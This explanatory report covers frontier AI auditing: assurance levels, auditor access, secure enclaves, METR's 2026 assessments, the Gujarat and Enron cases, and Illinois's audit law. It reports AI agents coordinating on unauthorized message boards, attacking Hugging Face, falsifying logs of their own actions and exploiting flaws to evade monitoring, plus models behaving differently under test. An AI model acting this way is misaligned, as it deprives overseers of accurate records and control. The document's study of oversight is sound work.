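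At AAL-1, the auditor examines one model. The company supplies its policy, the signed report, a written statement of when staff first used the model, and query access to several checkpoints. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities and interviews a few key people. These checks could reveal that the report was signed after staff first used the model, or that the company's tests missed an ability any competent evaluator would find. If the company gives a false date, the auditor probably won't notice.

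At AAL-2, the auditor picks several models, ideally including one that the company did not suggest. The auditor also requests samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocated its chips, and release checklists with any exceptions. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests and asks both engineers and safety staff when they started using each model. If an engineer remembers working with a model in March but its safety report dates from April, that casts doubt on the claim. A clean result applies only to the models in the sample.

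At AAL-3, the auditor tries to establish that the list of models is complete, which requires compute accounting. Say the developer has 100,000 H100 chips. In a 30-day month they provide 72 million chip-hours. If the logs of known jobs add up to 68 million, 4 million remain unexplained. At half the chip's peak speed, that is enough for:

4 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 4.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

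This gap is about a fourteenth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the state laws, so the auditor could rule out a hidden training run of that size in that month. A year of such gaps would add up to about 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to the threshold, so the auditor has to keep a running total. The method also can't detect a few employees trying out an untested checkpoint, which matters for this particular claim, because they would use so little computing power that it would disappear inside the gap. The auditor therefore also needs continuous logs of who opened which model, and access to internal messages about safety.

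At AAL-4, the auditor assumes the company may have forged those logs. The auditor also asks for chips that sign records of their own state, destructive tests on sample chips to look for tampering, visits at short notice, and rewards for employees who report hidden computing. Several teams that share no tools or staff check the same facts.

### Queries, internals, records and people

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the argument about access that later work builds on. Most evaluators have black-box access, which lets them only query the model and see its answers. White-box access adds the model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer) and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access gives the auditor some of these internals. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about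 how the company built and uses the model, such as code, training data and internal test results.

Their central point is that one bad answer proves a model has a fault, but no practical number of good answers can rule it out, because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. An auditor who can see the model's internals can search much more efficiently, by calculating which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure. Training the model on a few harmful examples can also bring back abilities that the developer had only suppressed.

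Casper and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's opinions. An auditor limited to queries can only collect cases in which the model did not pander to a conservative or a liberal. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be much stronger evidence against sycophancy, since the model could hardly pander to a view it did not represent internally.

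*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least query access. Queries show what a system does in practice, regardless of its internals, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, and leave open how valuable deeper access is.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying how much of a model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor was. When the task was to estimate whether a classifier treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor generally helped more than access to the classifier's internals. This makes sense because the difference is in the classifier's outputs.

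The results were different for detecting lies by language models, which the researchers scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to internal layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one layer. Further layers added almost nothing. A developer might therefore meet most of an auditor's need by revealing a single layer, a much smaller concession than handing over the weights.

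But these detectors were trained on models instructed to deceive. On other types of lie, the average score of the best-equipped detectors fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one type, more access made detection worse. An auditor with full access may therefore still lack a test that works.

Nor do a model's internals show how the company behaves. For that the auditor needs records and people:

- Training records can reveal a trait that the finished model no longer shows. Charnock and colleagues cite a measurement on OpenAI's o3, which went from mentioning that it might be under test in 2 per cent of cases to over 20 per cent during one stretch of training. Worrying reasoning can also rise during training and then disappear from view.
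- Compute allocation shows which projects received chips, and when.
- Governance papers, such as release checklists, board minutes and incident logs, show whether managers overruled the safety team and what happened after an alarm.
- Interviews supply what nobody wrote down, although staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels that the auditor can't see.

Charnock and colleagues recommend combining these sources and giving outsiders the same access as employees who do similar work. A developer that refused a request would have to give a specific reason. This seems the right default because an auditor can't always know in advance what to ask for. In a pilot at Anthropic, for instance, the evaluator METR found that changing one setting could hide an AI agent's activity from the company's monitoring. An outsider who didn't know the infrastructure would have been very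 unlikely to spot this flaw.

### Keeping both sides' secrets

The simplest protection is a reading room. The auditor works at the developer's offices on a company laptop, leaves personal devices outside, and takes away only notes that the company has screened for secrets. Other fields have done this for years. Charnock and colleagues point to European Central Bank inspectors, who work in lockable offices with read-only access to a bank's systems, and to patent lawsuits, in which experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer and can't take copies away.

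A developer can also split its secrets between audit teams. For example, one team might see the model's internals and another the computing records. Companies planning a merger use "clean teams" similarly. But then nobody may see how the parts fit together, which brings back the abstraction errors that a company-wide audit is meant to avoid. A lead auditor has to combine the teams' findings and needs enough access to judge them.

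A newer idea is to have an AI model read documents that are too sensitive to share and write summaries for the auditor that omit the sensitive details. This could save a lot of negotiation, but a summary may leave out something important, and the company might control the model that writes it. A sensible safeguard would be to let the auditor check a random sample of summaries against the originals.

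Auditors have secrets of their own, chiefly their test questions, which lose their value if the developer trains on them. A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a protected environment on a chip that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them.
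2. One party starts the enclave with agreed software. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of that software and signs it. The signed report is called an attestation.
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. Any change to the software produces a different fingerprint.
4. The developer sends in its model and the evaluator sends in its questions, both over encrypted connections.
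5. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed result.

Google used this procedure for its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model on an Nvidia H100. The questions covered subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, examined the answers, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

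The pilot shows that the method works with a commercial model, but the evaluators still had to trust Google more than the design intends. Google could not rewrite all its proprietary code in a form that outsiders could inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Google also owned the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge these limits. They have not yet extended the method to the linked clusters of chips that the largest models need. They report that the enclave slows the computation by less than 5 per cent, and that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the hardware.

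An enclave alone also doesn't show that customers or employees get the same model the evaluator tested. To show this, the developer would have to publish a fingerprint of the weights and let someone check it against the models in use.

### The risk and cost of deep access

Developers object that each outsider with deep access adds a risk that secrets will leak. This objection is strong when model weights would be sent to an auditor's own office. Even partial access can be risky, since Casper and colleagues note that some combinations of internal values might let an auditor reconstruct the weights. The objection is weaker when auditors work on site, because they can use company machines under supervision, whereas remote evaluators need login credentials that attackers can steal. A developer's own engineers may also be a greater risk than its auditors, because rivals regularly try to hire them,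 while an auditor can agree to a waiting period before joining a competitor.

Even with precautions, an auditor who works for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas between them. Documents can also end up in court, as when a judge ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The precautions can also limit what evaluators find. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators physically away from unrelated operations, but they also value the unexpected findings that come from being in the building. A developer that separates evaluators too strictly will get few of those findings.

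Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million a year. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 0.2 per cent of that revenue. These estimates may prove low. In a six-day on-site investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research used about $400,000 worth of AI models just to help analyse the records. The largest developers can still afford audits at these prices. The shortage of qualified auditors is a tighter limit than money, because a team that spends a year inside one company can't test another company's models. That is a good reason to reserve the deepest audits for the few developers nearest the frontier.

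### A company that deceives its auditor

The hardest objection to audits is that a company determined to cheat could still pass. It could give auditors a better-behaved model than the one it uses, train a model on the test questions, leave a model off the list it gives auditors, or coach its staff on what to say.

Goyal and colleagues tested a simple fraud, in which a developer answers one query with the model's response to a different one. They used small classifiers, so the exact scores are weak evidence about language models. An auditing network given only the final answers did no better than chance, however many queries it made, because every answer looked plausible and nothing in it showed which input it belonged to. Detection improved when the network had access to internal layers, including the one closest to the input. Faking a consistent set of activations is also harder than faking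 one answer.

Auditors can check for other kinds of deception too. At AAL-2, the auditor compares statistical patterns in the answers of the audited and deployed models to see whether they are the same model. Distinctive strings hidden in the test questions can later reveal that a company trained on them. Compute accounting puts an upper bound on the size of any hidden model. Unannounced visits make it harder for a developer to hide problems beforehand, although it needs some notice to arrange supervision and interviews. If a company withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavorable conclusion, as auditors in other fields do.

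Still, the objection is right about the audits that are feasible today. AAL-1 and AAL-2 assume that the company is basically honest, so a clean result shouldn't reassure anyone with good reason to doubt that. They are worth doing because carelessness is probably more common than fraud, and because a company that lies to an auditor has to keep its documents, logs and employees consistent with the lie. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very skeptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They designed AAL-4 for such cases, including agreements between rival states.

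Records can also be false even when nobody at the company has lied. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents learned to falsify the logs of their own actions. Charnock and colleagues report that this affected about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR and Redwood Research reviewed, and that around 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing. To find out what such agents did, an auditor needs records that the agents could not alter, such as network logs kept on a separate system.

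## Carrying out an audit and reporting the result

Auditors in most industries work through much the same steps, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to borrow them. Take again the developer that claims no checkpoint receives real work until its safety team has signed a report on the model's dangerous abilities. An audit of that claim would go roughly like this:

1. The two sides fix the claim and the criteria. A contract sets out the scope, each side's duties and what the auditor may publish. Before seeing any results, the auditor writes down what would count as a failure, such as a model that started work the day before the signature, or a report with no cyber tests in it. Scientists call this pre-registration. It stops an auditor from deciding afterwards that an awkward result was never part of the question.
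2. The auditor collects records. It asks for a whole category, such as every release checklist from the past year, and draws its own sample. It also keeps a list of what it requested and what the company refused.
3. The auditor tests the systems. It first confirms that the model it has received is the one in use, with the same settings, and then tries hard to make the safeguards fail. Models may behave differently when tested than they do at work.
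4. The auditor interviews staff. This works best after a first look at the records, because the auditor can then ask an engineer about a particular model and a particular week.
5. The company corrects factual errors. It sees the draft findings, points out mistakes and supplies evidence the auditor missed. The auditor records each objection and its own answer.
6. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each criterion, states its assurance level, and explains its reasoning well enough for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps.
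7. The auditor reports. The board and senior executives get everything, and in some cases a regulator does too. The public gets at least the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions. If the company writes the public summary, the auditor confirms that it is fair.
8. The auditor states when the conclusion expires, and which changes would end it sooner.

The first step is hard because there are no generally accepted detailed criteria for frontier AI yet. Auditors have to put them together from laws, technical standards, the company's own promises and expert judgment. A developer that chose the measures and pass marks could largely determine the result of its own audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to make those choices, and to widen the scope if they find something unexpected.

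The fifth step, in which the company comments on the draft, is the easiest for it to abuse, because it can use its comments to soften a verdict as well as to correct a date. Arbitration can settle the disputes that remain, but outside readers can judge how the company's comments changed the report only if the auditor keeps a record of them.

### Three assessments from 2026

METR carried out three quite different assessments in 2026 and described its terms with the companies each time. The narrowest, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), covers one section of an Anthropic report. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers four companies. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a single incident, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

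| | Anthropic review | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A non-public supplement, and answers to METR's questions | The most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI; non-public facts about their abilities, use and monitoring | About 1,300 agent transcripts; over 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged; talks with nine researchers |
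| Time | 6 March to 27 April | Assessment window of 16 February to 16 March | Six days on site between 29 July and 16 August |
| Main finding | The risk is very low, but Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish this | Internal agents could plausibly start small unauthorized operations, but not highly robust ones | About 1,200 agents communicated without permission, and about 700 joined the attack |
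| Redactions | None | Each company could remove or anonymize non-public facts about itself | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms |
| Control of publication | Anthropic could veto the review | No company could veto the public report, but any could withdraw beforehand | METR published after OpenAI's redactions and comments |

#### Anthropic's staff survey

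Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them, among other things, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

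The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50 per cent. METR objected that an employee who chose it might have meant 1 per cent or 49 per cent, so the answer couldn't support a claim of very low risk. It also thought the survey's title and wording might nudge people towards low answers.

Five of the 16 participants had at first given some other answer. Anthropic followed up with those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. However, one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR graded this as a significant issue, the middle of its three grades, which means that it adds real uncertainty but doesn't overturn the main conclusion.

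Anthropic received a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. METR expected the company to correct the statement about the survey, so it wrote an updated review without that complaint and one minor one. But it also published the original, and recommends that people read that version (METR, 2026). This seems a good way to handle corrections, because Anthropic got credit for fixing a mistake and readers could still see that it had made one. METR's overall opinion of the evidence was the same in both versions. Its main reasons for accepting that the risk was very low were its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a field of research.

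Anthropic didn't use its veto over publication of METR's review. Even an unused veto is a problem, because readers can't count the reviews that companies have suppressed. But Anthropic had let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if nothing was published.

#### Four companies and a silent exit

The Frontier Risk Report looked for what METR calls rogue deployments, groups of AI agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. METR asked whether the agents inside each company had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. The companies let METR examine their models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

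METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts METR could use before it wrote the public report. As a courtesy, the companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small edits for accuracy. This is better than a company veto, because the companies controlled the use of non-public facts about themselves but had no formal say over the conclusions.

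The companies could, however, leave at any point before they approved those facts, without anyone being told. The public report covers four companies, but under these terms a fifth could have taken part, disliked its private report and dropped out without readers ever knowing.

METR also acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction. It says it made these compromises because its work depends on good relations with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing public contradicts them, but the full picture was probably somewhat less flattering than the published one.

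#### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the Hugging Face attack. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the hacking test had encouraged the behavior. The questions did not cover how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

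The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* criticizes the narrow scope and the short time on site. The criticism is fair, because the agreed dates ended on 13 July. OpenAI has said that its agents were using unauthorized message boards from May and kept compromising the company's systems after 13 July. Finding the causes would require much more access. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and run experiments to test whether removing parts of the data changes the behavior.

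OpenAI gave METR more access as the work went on. It had planned a two-day visit, but invited the team back twice after METR pointed out gaps in the data. At first METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. This kind of search will find the attackers but may miss agents that did something else. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board.

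METR then checked whether this set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Any auditor with two sets of records that ought to match could use this test. The test can't prove that nothing is missing. If 3 per cent of messages came from agents outside the set, a random sample of 100 would still include none of those messages about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

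Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, and nobody could read them all in six days. METR gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents missed data, invented differences between two datasets and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were investigating. METR spot-checked their work and found no lies, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed any. Large audits will continue to have this problem. Having another developer's model repeat a sample of the analysis would be a sensible check, if the company allowed it.

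METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. It states at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. METR also acknowledges that it considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting.

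The same company disclosed much less about another review that overlapped with this one. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week pilot in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, found flaws that could have let agents avoid OpenAI's monitoring. The public got only a broad summary of the 61 pages OpenAI received, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

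### The dismissals at OpenAI

About five weeks after METR published its account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact for the investigation.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, traces the events to 1 September, when a news site published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to an outside researcher. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt had worked on the METR investigation while at Redwood Research, and METR has since hired him. He denies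 leaking anything confidential to the news site.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement, it added that they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it thinks they mishandled.

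The researchers dispute this account. Korbak says a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He had argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access, and he believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

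Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He had shared a monitoring proposal with Greenblatt, but says he had permission to speak to him and removed company secrets first. Wang says the reason she heard was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI says the access itself wasn't the problem. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. METR declined to comment.

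The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, notes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but that mainly reflects OpenAI's reputation. An employer may have legal reasons for saying little about a dismissal. But a vague explanation frightens more people than a precise one, because nobody knows which conduct to avoid. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties.

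The three also feared that OpenAI would use the affair as an excuse to stop working with METR. That has not happened so far. An internal memo stated strong agreement with their recommendations, which included keeping outside assessors. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors and set out protocols on matters such as disputes, publication and discussions with employees.

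Whoever is right, the case shows a gap in the interview step. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. An audit contract could do this by listing the approved channels and forbidden subjects, and by promising not to penalize anyone who follows these rules. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly does this by telling employees to share information except in listed categories, such as the design of its models. Clear rules would also protect the company, because it could cite the specific rule an employee broke. The law offers little help, since California's SB 53 doesn't protect reports to an outside auditor.

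### What audits of online platforms have produced

The EU's Digital Services Act requires annual audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The first reports appeared in late 2024. The companies choose and pay their own auditors. Large accounting firms took much of the work. EY audited Google and Meta, and KPMG audited TikTok. X used FTI Consulting, and the foundation behind Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, which specializes in auditing algorithms.

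The auditor grades the platform's compliance with each legal obligation as positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative grade makes the overall opinion negative, so negative opinions were common in the first round, even for platforms that had met most of their obligations. Readers therefore learn very little from the overall opinion and more from the grades for individual obligations. After any opinion that isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not following them.

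Critics of the first round complained that auditors mostly checked whether procedures existed and said much less about whether those procedures reduced harm. They also objected that auditors relied heavily on the benchmarks platforms use to judge their own compliance, which the EU's audit rules require platforms to share with the auditor. The auditors justifiably replied that the law uses words like "reasonable" and "effective" without defining them, and that a firm can't give a confident opinion without something to measure against. Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating, which were often the ones the public cared about most.

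Illinois may get similar results when its AI audits begin in 2028, because auditors will largely check each developer against its own framework, even if that framework is vague.

### When a conclusion expires

A finding about a fixed past period doesn't go out of date. An auditor might establish, for example, that between January and June a company gave no checkpoint real work before its safety report. A finding that the company's procedures prevent such early use holds only while those procedures are in place. Readers usually want to know whether the procedures prevent early use, so an auditor who has tested only what happened during the period should say so.

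An audit's conclusions may soon be out of date. METR's review of Anthropic applies to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR notes that it doesn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had when the review came out in May. The Frontier Risk Report describes the agents that companies had in February and March. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. It designed the assessment to be scheduled by date rather than by public release, so that it also covers models used only inside a company.

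Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often if they change faster. An auditor might review governance and security culture once or twice a year, and training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen. Software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as the settings of a live service. For the developer in the example, a program could compare the models in use each day with the list of signed safety reports and alert the auditor to any model without one. The alert has to go directly to the auditor, who would otherwise have to take the company's word.

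Under this scheme, each conclusion lists the conditions it depends on, and the auditor flags or downgrades the conclusion when one of those conditions changes. An auditor might write that a finding holds for one model version until 31 December, or until the company alters its sign-off procedure or gives its agents wider permissions. Deciding which changes matter is difficult. Financial auditors can ask whether an error is large compared with a company's profits, but there is no agreed equivalent for a model that has become slightly better at hacking. Until there is one, a fixed date is a useful backstop because it doesn't depend on anybody noticing a change.

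### How to read an audit report

Suppose a developer announces, "In March, an independent firm tested Model 4 against our safety framework and found no critical issues." This statement could be entirely true even if the audit was nearly worthless.

The model name and date in an audit result, such as "Model 4" and "March", are the easiest parts to check. If the company now sells Model 4.5, or has since given Model 4 access to email and payment tools, the result doesn't cover the current product. A good report gives the exact version, the settings and the date testing ended, which may be months before publication.

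The phrase "Tested Model 4" also suggests a narrow scope. The scope section should list what the auditor left out, such as security or internal models, and why. Readers should treat an omission very differently if the company denied access than if the auditor ran out of time.

An audit "against our safety framework" uses criteria that the company chose. A reader then needs to know whether the auditor could add its own tests or say that the framework itself was too weak. METR did something similar in its review of Anthropic, criticizing both the survey's questions and how Anthropic had reported the answers.

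An audit that reports "no critical issues" may still have found many lesser ones. METR found no critical issues in its review but still judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Readers should check how each grade is defined, how many tests the auditor planned and ran, and which results went against the company. If a long audit of a complicated company reports no negative findings, either the auditor wasn't thorough or someone removed them.

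The announcement also leaves out who controlled publication. A trustworthy report discloses whether the company could veto publication, what kinds of material it redacted, and whether the auditor thinks those redactions affect the conclusions. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations and marks each one as a partnership or as work with no company involvement. Evaluators who partner with a company usually see more than outsiders do but can usually say less about what they find.

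## Choosing, licensing and paying auditors

In most audit markets, the audited company picks its auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. The people who rely on the report, such as investors, regulators or the public, have no say in these decisions. Clients tend to leave harsh auditors for lenient ones, so the market can reward leniency even if nobody asks for it.

An audit firm with few clients has a stronger financial incentive to hide problems than one with many. Suppose a firm has four clients and expects to earn $1.5 million in profit from each over the next five years. If it reports a serious problem at one of them, that client leaves and the firm keeps $4.5 million of its expected $6 million. If it hides the problem, it keeps all $6 million unless someone finds out, in which case it loses its licence and every client. Hiding the problem is therefore more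 profitable on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 1.5 ÷ 6, or 25 per cent. That threshold falls to 10 per cent for a firm with ten clients and rises to 100 per cent for a firm with one, which loses its only client whether it reports the problem or is caught hiding it. Real auditors also have consciences and reputations, but an AI auditor with only one or two frontier developers as clients is uncomfortably close to the single-client case.

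### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from a field experiment on factory pollution in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports the two-year experiment, which was run with the state of Gujarat's pollution regulator. The state required many plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. The regulator licensed these auditors, but the plants chose and paid them.

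The experiment covered 473 plants. A random 240 of them carried on as before. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator changed the rules:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
3. They sent technical staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
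4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for readings that matched the repeat checks.

The researchers also checked readings at plants under the old rules and found that this system had largely failed. Auditors' figures clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, when 59 per cent actually did.

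Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. Incompetence or poor instruments are therefore unlikely to explain the false reports under the old rules.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. Independent teams measured emissions after the audits and found them 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely plants differ). The average reduction was modest, but most of it came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose if the regulator knew their true emissions.

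The experiment tested the changes as a package, so its results don't clearly separate the effect of each one. The arithmetic above suggests they reinforce one another. Random assignment and central payment remove most of what an auditor gains by pleasing a client, and then even a small chance of a repeat check is enough to make the expected loss from lying larger than the expected gain. The experiment also shows that licensing auditors doesn't ensure honesty, since the dishonest auditors all had licences.

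Auditing frontier AI differs from auditing factory pollution. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, and an engineer could quickly repeat a reading and compare it with a legal limit. An AI auditor may have to judge whether a set of safeguards is adequate, and two honest auditors could disagree. Paying AI auditors to match a repeat check might only teach them to give the conventional answer. The first two changes don't require auditors to agree on measurements, so they should transfer to AI more easily.

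### Enron and Facebook

Enron, an American energy company, kept large debts off its accounts and collapsed in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and another $27 million for consulting and other work, so an audit partner who upset Enron put both sums at risk.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors' work. Listed companies fund the board through a compulsory fee. The act also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to their audit clients and required the lead partner on an audit to step down after five years. It gave the choice of auditor to a committee of the company's independent directors, but the company still pays the auditor.

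The problem at Facebook had more to do with what the auditor examined. After the US Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of deceiving users about privacy, a settlement required the company to get an outside assessment every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, whose assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that the company's privacy controls worked effectively. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained Facebook users' data without their permission. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people might be affected.

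PwC tested controls that Facebook itself had described, and it relied heavily on what Facebook's managers said. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission issued a new order that barred assessors from relying primarily on management's statements and gave the Commission the power to approve the assessor.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois is the first US state to require audits of frontier developers. The state House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate passed it 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The audit rules appear in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's entire text in May. Legislators amended the bill twice more before passing it, but law firms' accounts of the signed act describe the same main duties.

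From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the section on safety frameworks and transparency reports. That section also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor should check the company's public statements. The audit does not cover incident reporting, which falls under a different section.

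The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Illinois doesn't license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. An accounting firm that had contracted with a few safety researchers could probably qualify. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, although there are no detailed ones for frontier AI yet.

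Under the law, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. Both rules are sensible, but American accountants worked under similar ones when Andersen audited Enron, and the ordinary fees created the conflict of interest. The amendment doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term covers a large consulting contract or shares that one of the auditor's staff kept from an earlier job at the developer. The auditor must at least disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit.

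Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers consider a trial audit before 2028. This is good advice for the developers, but a firm that coached a company through the trial would be a poor choice to conduct the actual audit.

The auditor gets access to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials at the developer's premises. The text doesn't mention interviews or access to computer systems, and a reluctant developer might argue that neither counts as "materials".

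The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The report must also describe the methods and name the people involved. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary. The text does not require the auditor to confirm that the summary is fair.

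The state may never see the whole report. The developer sends a redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, and the law gives them access on request only to a version "with redactions". DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reads the enacted law the same way and finds no explicit right for any state body to see an unredacted copy. However, the amendment exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so its drafters must have expected officials to obtain some. An attorney general could presumably demand an unredacted copy in an investigation, but the developer may have redacted the information most useful for deciding whether to investigate.

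### The FRONTIER Act

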